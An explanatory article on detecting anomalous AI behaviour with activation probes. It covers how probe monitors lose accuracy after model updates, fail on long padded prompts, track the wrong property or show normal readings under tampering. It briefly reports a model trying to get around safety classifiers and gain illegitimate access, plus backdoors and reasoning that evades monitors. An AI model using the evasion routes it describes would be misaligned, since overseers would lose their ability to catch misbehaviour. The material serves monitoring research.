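# Detecting anomalous AI behaviour when internal monitoring signals are unreliable

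## Monitors, signals and anomalies

A monitor of an AI system is software that runs alongside the system and raises an alarm when the system appears to misbehave. Some monitors use the system's visible behaviour, such as the text it writes or the commands it runs. Others use internal signals, which are the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. Anomaly detection is monitoring for departures from normal operation, including ones that nobody described beforehand. Internal signals are useful for this because they take little compute to collect and are available before the output. But they can go missing, drift after an update or measure the wrong thing, and an operator then has to find misbehaviour without relying on them.

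*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave two reasons for wanting anomaly detectors. The first came from nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators need warning of hazards before an accident. A detector helps them only if it catches most hazards and rarely raises false alarms, since too many false alarms lead people to stop responding. The second reason was misuse. Familiar forms of misuse are the easiest to block, so malicious users do better with new methods.

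### From a request to an alarm

Suppose a user asks a language model to find a weakness in a piece of code. Software splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network passes these through a stack of layers, each of which computes activations, the internal numbers that the next layer uses. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers share a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, this vector contains 4,096 numbers (Bakker and Louizos, 2026, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*). The network computes the next token of its answer from the final state of the residual stream, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

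A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to report a property of the input or of the model's behaviour. It sits beside the path from request to answer and takes a copy of the numbers that pass. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe several designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest takes the activation vector xⱼ of every token j at one layer in the middle of the network and computes

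score = σ(b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n)

Here w is a list of learned weights, w·xⱼ is the weighted sum of the numbers in one token's vector, n is the number of tokens, b is a learned constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Engineers find w and b by training on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the alarm sounds, and the developer can step in instead of letting the model continue its answer.

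A small invented example shows the arithmetic and a weakness of averaging. Suppose a request has three tokens with weighted sums of −2, −1 and 6, and b is 0. The average is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 produces an alarm. If the user then pastes in 997 more tokens of harmless code, each with a weighted sum of −1, the average falls to −0.994 and the score to about 0.27, and the request no longer triggers the alarm. Kramár and colleagues found this effect at full scale. Their averaging probe missed 14% of short attack prompts, but 99% of attacks embedded in very long prompts full of code.

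An instrument is whatever produces the reading that a monitor uses, such as the probe, a log of commands or a camera. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for vehicles and robots, sorts external monitors by whether they read the learned model's input, its internal representation or its output. An activation probe reads the internal representation, so it can respond before the model has written anything, but its reading is meaningful only relative to the internal numbers of one particular network.

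### Probes in deployed products

Two large developers say in their own publications that they use activation probes in products. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and report that the findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The experiments covered only the user's prompt, and the researchers leave probes on the model's output to future work.

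Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published more about how its probes fit into a larger system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is generating its answer, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model, examines the exchange. The final score combines the two, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In December 2025, the researchers tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real requests without controlling what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the combined system marked 0.05% for refusal.

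Much of the interest in probes comes from how little computation they add. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion. Anthropic estimates that the whole two-stage system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

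When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it announced further probes to detect cyber misuse (Carlini, Lucas et al.). These probes "measure activations within the model as it generates a response", and the company said it might later use them to block traffic in real time.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's biology safeguard starts with a fast topic classifier. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a language model that reviews the tool use and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents after each session and passes suspicious cases to people. Neither account mentions activations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI uses probes elsewhere.

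### Measuring a detector

To set a threshold, an operator needs to know what scores look like when nothing is wrong. The operator learns this from a trusted set, which consists of examples where they believe the system behaves normally and for normal reasons. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that a detector wrongly flags. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, compared classifiers after adjusting each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The ordinary conversations in WildChat serve as the trusted set, and the 0.1% refusal rate serves as the false-positive rate.

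A false-positive rate belongs to a single threshold. Researchers who want to compare detectors across all thresholds usually report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. Take four cases. Two are abnormal, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two are normal, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Each abnormal case can be paired with each normal case, which makes four comparisons:

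| Abnormal case | Normal case | Abnormal case higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |

The abnormal case scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. A detector that scored cases at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The threshold is chosen separately and doesn't affect the AUROC. At a threshold of 0.7, this detector catches one of the two abnormal cases and flags no normal ones. At 0.3, it catches both abnormal cases but also flags one of the two normal ones, a false-positive rate of 50%.

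Both measures depend on the cases tested as well as the detector. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a separate safety classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. The standard version reached an AUROC of 0.965 on the BeaverTails prompt collection and 0.886 on Toxic-chat. A score on one population of cases is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another, and new populations keep appearing in deployment.

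### Three causes of one alarm

An alarm means that a reading crossed a threshold. At least three different events can bring that about, and they call for different responses.

A monitor may raise an alarm because the input is unlike its training data. To avoid the dilution described above, Kramár and colleagues tried a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens in a prompt instead of the average. After training on short prompts, it wrongly flagged 1.1% of short, harmless ones. It also flagged 82% of harmless coding requests padded with whole code repositories, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. With so many tokens, the probe is far more likely to pick up a stray high score. Nothing was wrong with the model, which was doing ordinary programming work. The researchers chose another design, which averages scores within short sliding windows and takes the highest average. It flagged 1.2%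 of the same long prompts. An operator who gets this kind of alarm should let the request through and train the probe on a wider range of data.

The system itself may behave abnormally. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that monitoring of the model's use inside the company had occasionally caught it trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. Monitoring exists to raise alarms like these, and the right response is to stop the system and investigate.

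Alternatively, the instrument may be faulty. Ferreira and colleagues list hardware defects that spoil a camera's picture, including shifted pixels and random noise. With such a defect, the monitor receives strange data even though the street in front of the car is normal. The operator should repair the camera or switch to a backup, and should also stop treating the absence of alarms as reassuring, because a faulty instrument can miss real problems as easily as it can trigger false alarms. Activation probes can become unreliable in a similar way. Bakker and Louizos point out that a change to the model can degrade a monitor that worked before.

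A reading can mislead because the input is new or because the instrument is faulty. The probe that flagged 82% of long prompts was still computing the function its designers had tested, and it would have given short prompts the same scores as before. A fault, by contrast, also changes the readings on familiar inputs, so rerunning the trusted set can help distinguish the two cases. If the scores have changed but the system's behaviour on those examples has not, the instrument or its connection to the system is suspect. Unchanged scores do not rule out a fault, because some faults are intermittent.

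A system can also behave abnormally without raising an alarm, because the monitor's reading stays normal. In July 2026, OpenAI explained why it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks, and observed that a model can take a series of individually acceptable steps towards a result that nobody would have approved. A check on single actions returns a normal reading at every step. Hendrycks and colleagues give an older example, in which an attacker has planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system that controls the door of a building. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case a certain piece of jewellery. The system admits anyone wearing it, and the door's log would record a routine admission.

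### The problem and its neighbours

The reading depends on three unknowns: whether the input is familiar or new, whether the system is behaving normally or abnormally, and whether the instrument is working or faulty. A simple threshold flags the system as abnormal whenever the reading is high, but that inference holds only if the instrument works and the input resembles the data used to set the threshold. The harder task is to decide whether the system is behaving abnormally from the input, any other available evidence, and a reading that may be missing or wrong, whether it is high or low.

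Adjusting the threshold cannot solve this, because a single number cannot separate eight combinations. The operator needs a second source of information. They can predict the reading from other measurements and look at the difference, which engineers call a residual. They can also compare the model with a second model trained to match it on ordinary inputs, or test the system in ways that don't use the original activations. Each option makes the operator rely on something other than the reading, and that can fail too.

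Out-of-distribution detection, a large research field, tests whether an input differs from the data on which a model was trained. It bears on only one of the three unknowns. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues object to treating it as a test of safety, because whether data is unusual does not determine whether it is dangerous. An out-of-distribution alarm would be useful if a vision model trained on Cityscapes, a common set of street scenes, encountered a dog on the road, since the model has no category for dogs and cannot label it correctly. But they also put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, at close to 91%, which means that roughly one answer in eleven was wrong even on images like those in the training data. They would rather judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions. That is a better target, but it still misses mechanistic anomalies,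 in which a system reaches an acceptable answer through an abnormal internal process.

The probes in Gemini and Claude belong to another neighbouring category, the classifier for a known harm. Such classifiers learn from labelled examples of the harm and do best on requests that resemble those examples. The probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of plainly worded short attacks, but 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, also did worse on the rewritten attacks, missing 21% of them compared with 8.6% of the plain ones. The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as requests to explain a famous data breach. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes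 pick up correlations in activations rather than causal variables. A probe that had partly learned the vocabulary of attacks would tend to flag harmless security questions in this way.

An anomaly detector can be built without examples of the harm, which is an advantage when the harm is caused by a method nobody has seen before. It needs a trusted set of examples in which the system behaved well. If the system misbehaved in some of them, the detector will learn to treat that misbehaviour as normal.

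## How internal signals become unreliable

A clean trusted set is not enough if the signal changes after the operator sets the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 works only while a reading of 0.7 means the same thing in deployment as it did in testing. This can stop being true for four reasons: the signal may be missing, it may have drifted, it may track a correlate of the intended property, or some process may have shaped it to look normal.

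A signal is missing when the monitor receives no usable number. The model's provider may not expose activations, a log may fail, or a new model may compute vectors of a different length from the old one's. A probe built for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so it cannot compute its weighted sum from the 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B's residual stream. Probes can also fail to transfer when the lengths match. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than chance. Without a usable signal, the detector has no score and its software falls back on a default. If the default is to let requests through, the operator sees no alarms, just as on a day without anomalies.

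A signal has drifted when a change in the model alters the numbers that a given input produces, even though the monitor still receives numbers of the right kind. The detector keeps computing scores, but they may now be too high or too low. The resulting loss of accuracy in a fixed probe is called staleness.

A signal tracks a correlate when it responds to a property that accompanied the intended one in the training data, rather than to the intended property itself. The detector performs well when the two properties occur together and fails when only one is present.

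A shaped signal looks normal because some process has pushed it towards normal values, even though the behaviour it should reveal continues. The detector raises no alarm, and its records look the same as they would if the system were behaving well.

### Fixed probes after a model update

Drift is the easiest of these conditions to study, because researchers can produce it by updating a model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models and applied the old probes to the new activations. The study covered four monitors:

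- harmfulness, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones
- privacy, which detects personal information in text
- high-stakes, which detects serious situations in prompts built from templates
- refusal-compliance, which separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them

Each probe took the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, or further training. Six of these used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the original ones. Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on refusals and safety, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three updates ran these adapters alongside the model,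 and three merged them into its weights. The seventh used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

Duan trained five probes for each combination, on different samples of the data, giving 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 test cells. Gemma lacked public checkpoints for three of the quantized versions, which removed 360 cells and left 2,520. Before the full run, Duan defined a serious loss as a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05. Duan also classed a probe as unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70. Each probe had to start at 0.75 or higher, to ensure that it worked initially.

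| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

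Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is designed to preserve what a model computes, and Duan suggests that it therefore leaves the activations almost unchanged. The contrast held at cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07, with serious losses in less than 7% of cells for quantization as a whole and more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merged and unmerged adapters produced nearly identical losses, so the cause is the training, not the way the software runs the adapter.

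The losses also varied by monitor. Across all updates, 57% of the privacy cells lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. The subject of the fine-tuning only partly predicted these differences. Training on privacy did the most damage to the privacy probes, but training on refusals left the refusal-compliance probes fairly stable.

Duan also trained a statistical model to rank probes by expected loss, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. For families of updates not in its training data, its ranking correlated with the observed ranking at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. Duan recommends using the statistical model to decide which probes to recheck first, but not as a replacement for rechecking.

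Some stages of training hardly change a signal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the direction of a probe, meaning its list of weights treated as an arrow, across the training stages of the open OLMo models. The directions after each later stage had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, which corresponds to an angle of less than four degrees. Between the base model and the later versions, the cosine similarity was 0.72 for the model with seven billion parameters, or an angle of about 44 degrees. An operator who fitted a probe to the base model would have faced a large change at the first stage after that and almost none afterwards.

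### A moved signal or an erased one

When a model update makes a probe unreliable, the update may have moved the information the probe used to a different place in the activations, or removed it. The probe can be repaired only if the information is still there.

Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. Harmless prompts lie near (0, 0), harmful ones lie near (2, 0), and a probe raises an alarm when the first number exceeds 1. An update to the model rotates the activations by a quarter turn, which puts harmful prompts near (0, 2). The first number is now close to 0 for every prompt, so the probe never raises an alarm, even though harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart as before. A new probe that uses the second number would separate them. If the update had instead moved both groups to (0, 0), no new probe could separate them.

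Retraining a probe can show whether fine-tuning erased the signal or left it in a form the old probe can no longer detect. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations for 42 cells and compared their AUROC with that of the frozen probes. The median new probe recovered 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen one had lost. For a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, that would mean recovering to about 0.898. A linear probe can only use information that is present in a simple form, so this recovery is hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the signal. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for the OLMo-3 models, where newly trained truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model, whatever the number of training labels.

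Training can, however, erase information from a model's activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes models trained with an objective that pulled their activations towards an imperfect reconstruction of themselves. This gradually removed the details that the reconstruction left out, and even newly trained probes lost accuracy. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not change, so an operator who checked only the quality of the model's output would have missed the loss.

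Dingeto also observed drift without erasure. When a model continued training, probes fitted earlier fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps, but Dingeto could still recover the information fully.

Because a retrained probe learns from labels, it may find a different feature that also happens to separate the test examples. Making the original probe work again without new labels would be stronger evidence.

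### Realignment without labels

Label-free realignment does this by translating the updated model's activations into the form that the old probe expects. The operator takes a set of prompts, runs each one through the old model and the updated model, and records both activations at the probe's layer. For prompt i, call these uᵢ and vᵢ. The operator then looks for a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, for instance by minimising

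‖Av₁ − u₁‖² + ‖Av₂ − u₂‖² + … + ‖Avₙ − uₙ‖²

The prompts don't need harmful or harmless labels, because each prompt's old activation is the target for its new one. In use, the monitor computes Av for each new activation v and passes the result to the unchanged probe. In the invented example, A would be a quarter turn in the opposite direction, which moves harmful prompts from (0, 2) back to (2, 0).

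Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe was not stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so Duan never had to use more demanding repairs, such as retraining with labels. The standard for a repair was lenient: recovering half of the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70. But many recoveries went well beyond that. The privacy probes had lost between 0.13 and 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought the best of them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

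Two controls show that the result depends on a real correspondence between the models. Duan replaced A with a random rotation, and separately fitted A to mismatched pairs, in which the old and new activations came from different prompts. Both changes made the probes much worse.

The map usually has to do more than rotate the activations. In Dingeto's experiments, a map of this type with an added constant vector restored the old probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and the rest required stretching the activations along some directions.

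Realignment requires access to the old model or stored activations from it. It also depends on the prompts used to fit the map A. If none of them resembles the behaviour that matters, A may not translate that behaviour correctly.

### Stable rankings with unstable thresholds

An update can leave a probe's AUROC unchanged and still make its alarm useless. If the update adds 1 to every score, abnormal cases still score above normal ones as often as before, but many harmless requests that used to score just below the threshold now exceed it.

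In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this effect in 16 updates between publicly released models. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed. They tested some updates on two datasets, which gave 18 test cases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. None met Duan's criteria for staleness.

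The false-positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B's base model was replaced by its instruction-tuned version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. After a later Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who tracked only AUROC would have missed both the rise in false alarms and the loss of detection.

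Shire and Kim found much smaller losses in AUROC than Duan did, and differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each probe before the update and averaged activations over many tokens, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers at the last token and included the fragile privacy monitor. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. Duan's figures of 43–54% are therefore rates across a broad grid of probes, and a carefully chosen probe may rank cases much more reliably after an update.

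The operator can detect a shifted threshold by running benign prompts kept from before the update through the new model and counting how many now trigger the alarm. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check flagged 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule built from Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 1.9% of them. The check cleared 88.6% of the remaining cases.

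The same prompts can be used to reset the threshold to the score that only 1% of them exceed on the updated model. In nine test cases, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. However, the probe may still catch fewer harmful prompts than it did before the update. After the first Mistral update, it caught 35.1% with the new threshold, down from 39.6%.

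Realigning a probe did not reliably repair its threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 updates or cases, in three groups of nine. The false-positive rate remained off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 with a flexible linear map, and in 13 with a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore expect to reset its threshold as well.

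### Angles to shared anchors

Instead of repairing a probe after each change, an operator can describe activations in a way that changes less. Bakker and Louizos choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new input by how similar its activation is to the activation of each anchor. The measure is the angle between the two vectors:

s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

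Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. If h(x) is the activation for input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the probe receives the list

r(x) = [ s(h(x), h(a₁)), s(h(x), h(a₂)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ)) ]

The list has k entries regardless of the activations' length, so a probe trained on one model can accept input from a model of another size. Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety monitoring. Their main version joins the residual stream from every layer into one vector before computing the angles, so nobody has to match one model's layers to another's. To move a probe to a new model, the operator runs the anchors through that model once, without labels.

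Rotating the vectors doesn't change the angles this probe uses as input, but stretching them unevenly can. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. After a quarter turn they become (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which are still 45 degrees apart. If an update instead doubles the second number, they become (1, 0) and (1, 2), which are about 63 degrees apart. Rotation explained only half of the drift that Dingeto measured, so using angles should reduce the effect of drift but not eliminate it.

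In their main tests, Bakker and Louizos trained each probe on one model, used it on another, and measured how much of the original AUROC above chance remained. When they chose the source probe by testing it on other labelled models, an average of 85% remained for safety monitoring, 88% for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct, and 91% for predicting the correct answer to trivia questions. In safety monitoring, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on BeaverTails prompts and from 0.875 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat.

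Transfer between models was weak on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes that predicted which of two answers was correct scored 0.891 on the model they were trained on but averaged 0.725 on other models, keeping only about 58% of their performance above chance. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, the model that answered these questions least accurately. Its own probe worked well but every other model's probe performed near chance on it, so the information was present in a form that those probes could not use.

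Probes trained on other models failed similarly on mathematics when applied to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They scored between 0.52 and 0.53, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached almost 0.79. GPT-OSS sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which Bakker and Louizos suggest as a possible cause, though their comparison cannot isolate it. An operator without labels from the new model would have had no direct way to discover either failure, so a good average score is not enough to trust an anchored probe on a particular model.

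Anchored probes also degraded less than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen models on refusal data. The test used XSTest, the same prompt collection used for Duan's refusal-compliance monitor. That monitor was the least fragile of the four, so a test on privacy probes would be more demanding.

### Signals that track a correlate

A probe can work as designed and still measure the wrong property. Checking for this requires changing a suspected correlate while keeping the intended property the same.

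Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran a test of this kind on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In five simulated tasks, they altered only the image that reached the model. One change covered part of the image with a black rectangle, and another shifted the image horizontally or vertically, as if the camera had moved. The objects, the instruction and the rule for success stayed the same, although the robot could later take a different path because it was acting on a different image.

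OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 attempts with unaltered images and 17 with the rectangle. Mahato and Ren trained a probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before the failure from much earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image, without using activations, scored 0.496.

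The high score has several possible explanations. The probe may have detected a sign of coming failure, or it may have learned how far the robot had got with the task. The training and test runs also began from the same object layouts, so the probe may have relied on scenes familiar from training. Detecting the rectangle alone would not explain the score, because the rectangle appeared in both early and late steps, but the probe could still depend on how the altered image changed over time.

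When Mahato and Ren applied the same probe, without retraining it, to failures with the shifted picture, the AUROC dropped to 0.689. A probe that responded only to the rectangle should have scored about 0.5, so something carried over. But the drop suggests that much of the probe's original performance depended on its training conditions. Mahato and Ren point out that what carried over could be a general response to poor images or to progress in the task. They propose testing the probe on new starting layouts and comparing it with a detector that uses only the images.

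The probe also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt when the images were normal. Some may have been justified, since the robot often failed under those conditions too. But the threshold came from the same runs, so new runs could produce more warnings. The AUROC of 0.972 on failed attempts gave little indication of how often the alarm would interrupt ordinary work.

Repairs designed for drift do not help when a probe tracks a correlate of the intended property. Realignment would restore the probe's original response, including its dependence on the wrong property. Retraining on the same examples would probably produce a new probe with the same dependence. The operator needs examples that separate the two properties, such as attempts that succeed with poor images and attempts that fail with clear ones.

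### Signals shaped to look normal

Activations and written reasoning can both fail to reveal misbehaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents this for activations read by a fixed probe, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its GPT-6 Astra model documents it for written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its written reasoning.

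Measurement tampering, in which a system makes measurements show a good outcome without bringing it about, creates the same difficulty for cameras and logs. In each case, the monitor receives a reading that looks normal.

### Matching remedies to conditions

| Condition | Remedies that could work | Remedies that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | An anchored probe, if the new model's activations are available; a substitute predictor, which estimates the signal from other measurements; a detector that does not read activations | A new threshold, since there is no score to compare with it |
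| Drifted, with the information intact | A new threshold, realignment or retraining, depending on what has changed | Continued use of the old probe and threshold because the AUROC looks stable |
| Drifted, with the information erased | Another source of evidence, or further training that restores the information | Realignment or a new probe on the same activations |
| Tracks a correlate | Training examples that separate the two properties; an independent measurement of the outcome | Realignment, a new threshold, or retraining on the same examples |
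| Shaped to look normal | Evidence that does not depend on the shaped signal | A new threshold or realignment based on ordinary inputs |

A substitute predictor is more useful when a signal is missing than when the signal tracks a correlate of what it is meant to measure. If the predictor is trained on past readings from a probe that tracked image quality, it will also learn to estimate image quality. The operator would then have two readings that agree but are wrong for the same reason.

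Before choosing from the table, the operator has to find out which condition applies. Rerunning stored prompts, which helped to separate a faulty instrument from a new kind of input, also reveals most drift. If the readings have changed, realignment or a retrained probe can show whether the information is still available. Unchanged readings are harder to interpret. A probe that tracks a correlate of the intended property gives its usual scores on familiar prompts, because the two still occur together there. A shaped signal may also look normal on those prompts, because the system may be behaving normally. To find either problem, the operator needs cases outside the stored set and a way to learn what the system did in them without relying on the probe.

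## Normal readings produced for abnormal reasons

A working instrument can give an accurate, normal-looking reading while something is wrong. A camera may show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there, or because a thief has put a photograph in front of the lens. The owner can't tell which from the picture, so they have to find out what produced it.

### A diamond on camera

The vault is the standard example in this field. Most later work cites the version in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay that Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in November 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when its output can't be trusted.

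In the example, a machine-learning model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses the predictions to choose between plans for protecting the diamond. Under most plans, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. Under a few, it predicts the same picture because somebody will have altered the cameras or left a fake. The owner wants to reject those few plans, but their predicted pictures may match the others pixel for pixel.

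ARC proposes to start from a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. Researchers would look for an explanation, π, of why the model's weights produce the prediction of a visible diamond in these situations. They would then check whether π also explains each new prediction of a visible diamond. If it doesn't, the prediction is a mechanistic anomaly, an output that may look normal but came from a different internal process than usual.

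The essay also gives a general form. Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x\*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary within the trusted set. Suppose the average is 0.60 and the new value is 0.95. If the usual reasons account for 0.33 of the 0.35 difference, little is left to explain. If they account for only 0.05, most of the difference has a new source.

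A mechanistic anomaly inside the model that predicts what the cameras will show reveals tampering in the vault only if the model represents that tampering in order to predict its effect. If the model were too weak to foresee that a photograph would be placed in front of the lens, it would contain no trace of the tampering.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses the term "mechanistic anomaly" more widely, to mean a change in a mechanism, which is any causal relationship between variables in a dataset. The work discussed here concerns the computation inside a neural network.

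### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A mechanistic anomaly need not involve a strange input or a mistaken output. Some invented cases from the vault show how the three can come apart:

| Case | Unusual input? | Wrong prediction? | Abnormal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner repaints the vault, and the diamond stays in place | Yes | No | No |
| On an ordinary day, the model misjudges a reflection | No | Yes | No |
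| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph, as the model predicted | Perhaps | No | Yes |

In the theft, the cameras do show a diamond, so the model's prediction is correct, and an operator who checked it against the footage would find no error. An out-of-distribution detector might flag the theft, but it would probably also flag the new paint.

ARC also lists cases from language models. A model may write that a character screams because it represents the character as frightened or because it represents the character as excited. The sentence can be the same in both cases, and neither reason is harmful. A detector that could separate such cases would show that the method works on distinctions nobody deliberately introduced.

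### The argument for detection

The case for mechanistic anomaly detection rests on three premises, which are that normal cases share an explanation, that tampering needs a different one, and that a detector can pick up the difference even if nobody understands either. If all three hold, an operator can catch a new kind of tampering using only examples of good behaviour.

The last premise makes the approach attractive. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that nobody can fully reverse-engineer the mechanisms of a large network. A detector would only have to flag that an unusual mechanism was active, and researchers could then study that case in detail.

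#### Normal cases share an explanation

A large network may have hundreds of ways to predict a stable picture, so a single tidy explanation is unlikely. ARC therefore allows for many. Suppose a picture of the diamond can arise for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N in the trusted set. The operator doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that the bad ones together account for at most a small fraction ε of the total. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

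sum of pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

The score of a new case is the smallest share of the effect that any plausibly good set of reasons explains. If the score is low, the picture could have come from a reason outside the good ones, so the operator treats it as suspect.

Suppose that among trusted pictures of the diamond, 70% arise because nobody touched it, 29.5% because a guard turned a thief away, and 0.5% because somebody altered a camera without the operator noticing. With ε at 1%, a plausibly good set has to cover 99% of the cases, so it must include the untouched diamond and the guard but can leave out the altered camera. A new case of successful guarding therefore scores 1 and a new case of tampering scores 0, even though the trusted set contains a little tampering.

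Suppose the guard has 59 tactics, each accounting for 0.5% of cases, and the model handles each one differently. A plausibly good set can leave out any one of them, so every honest use of a tactic also scores 0. Lowering ε below 0.5% would clear both the tactics and the tampering. No value of ε separates them, because each tactic is exactly as rare as the tampering.

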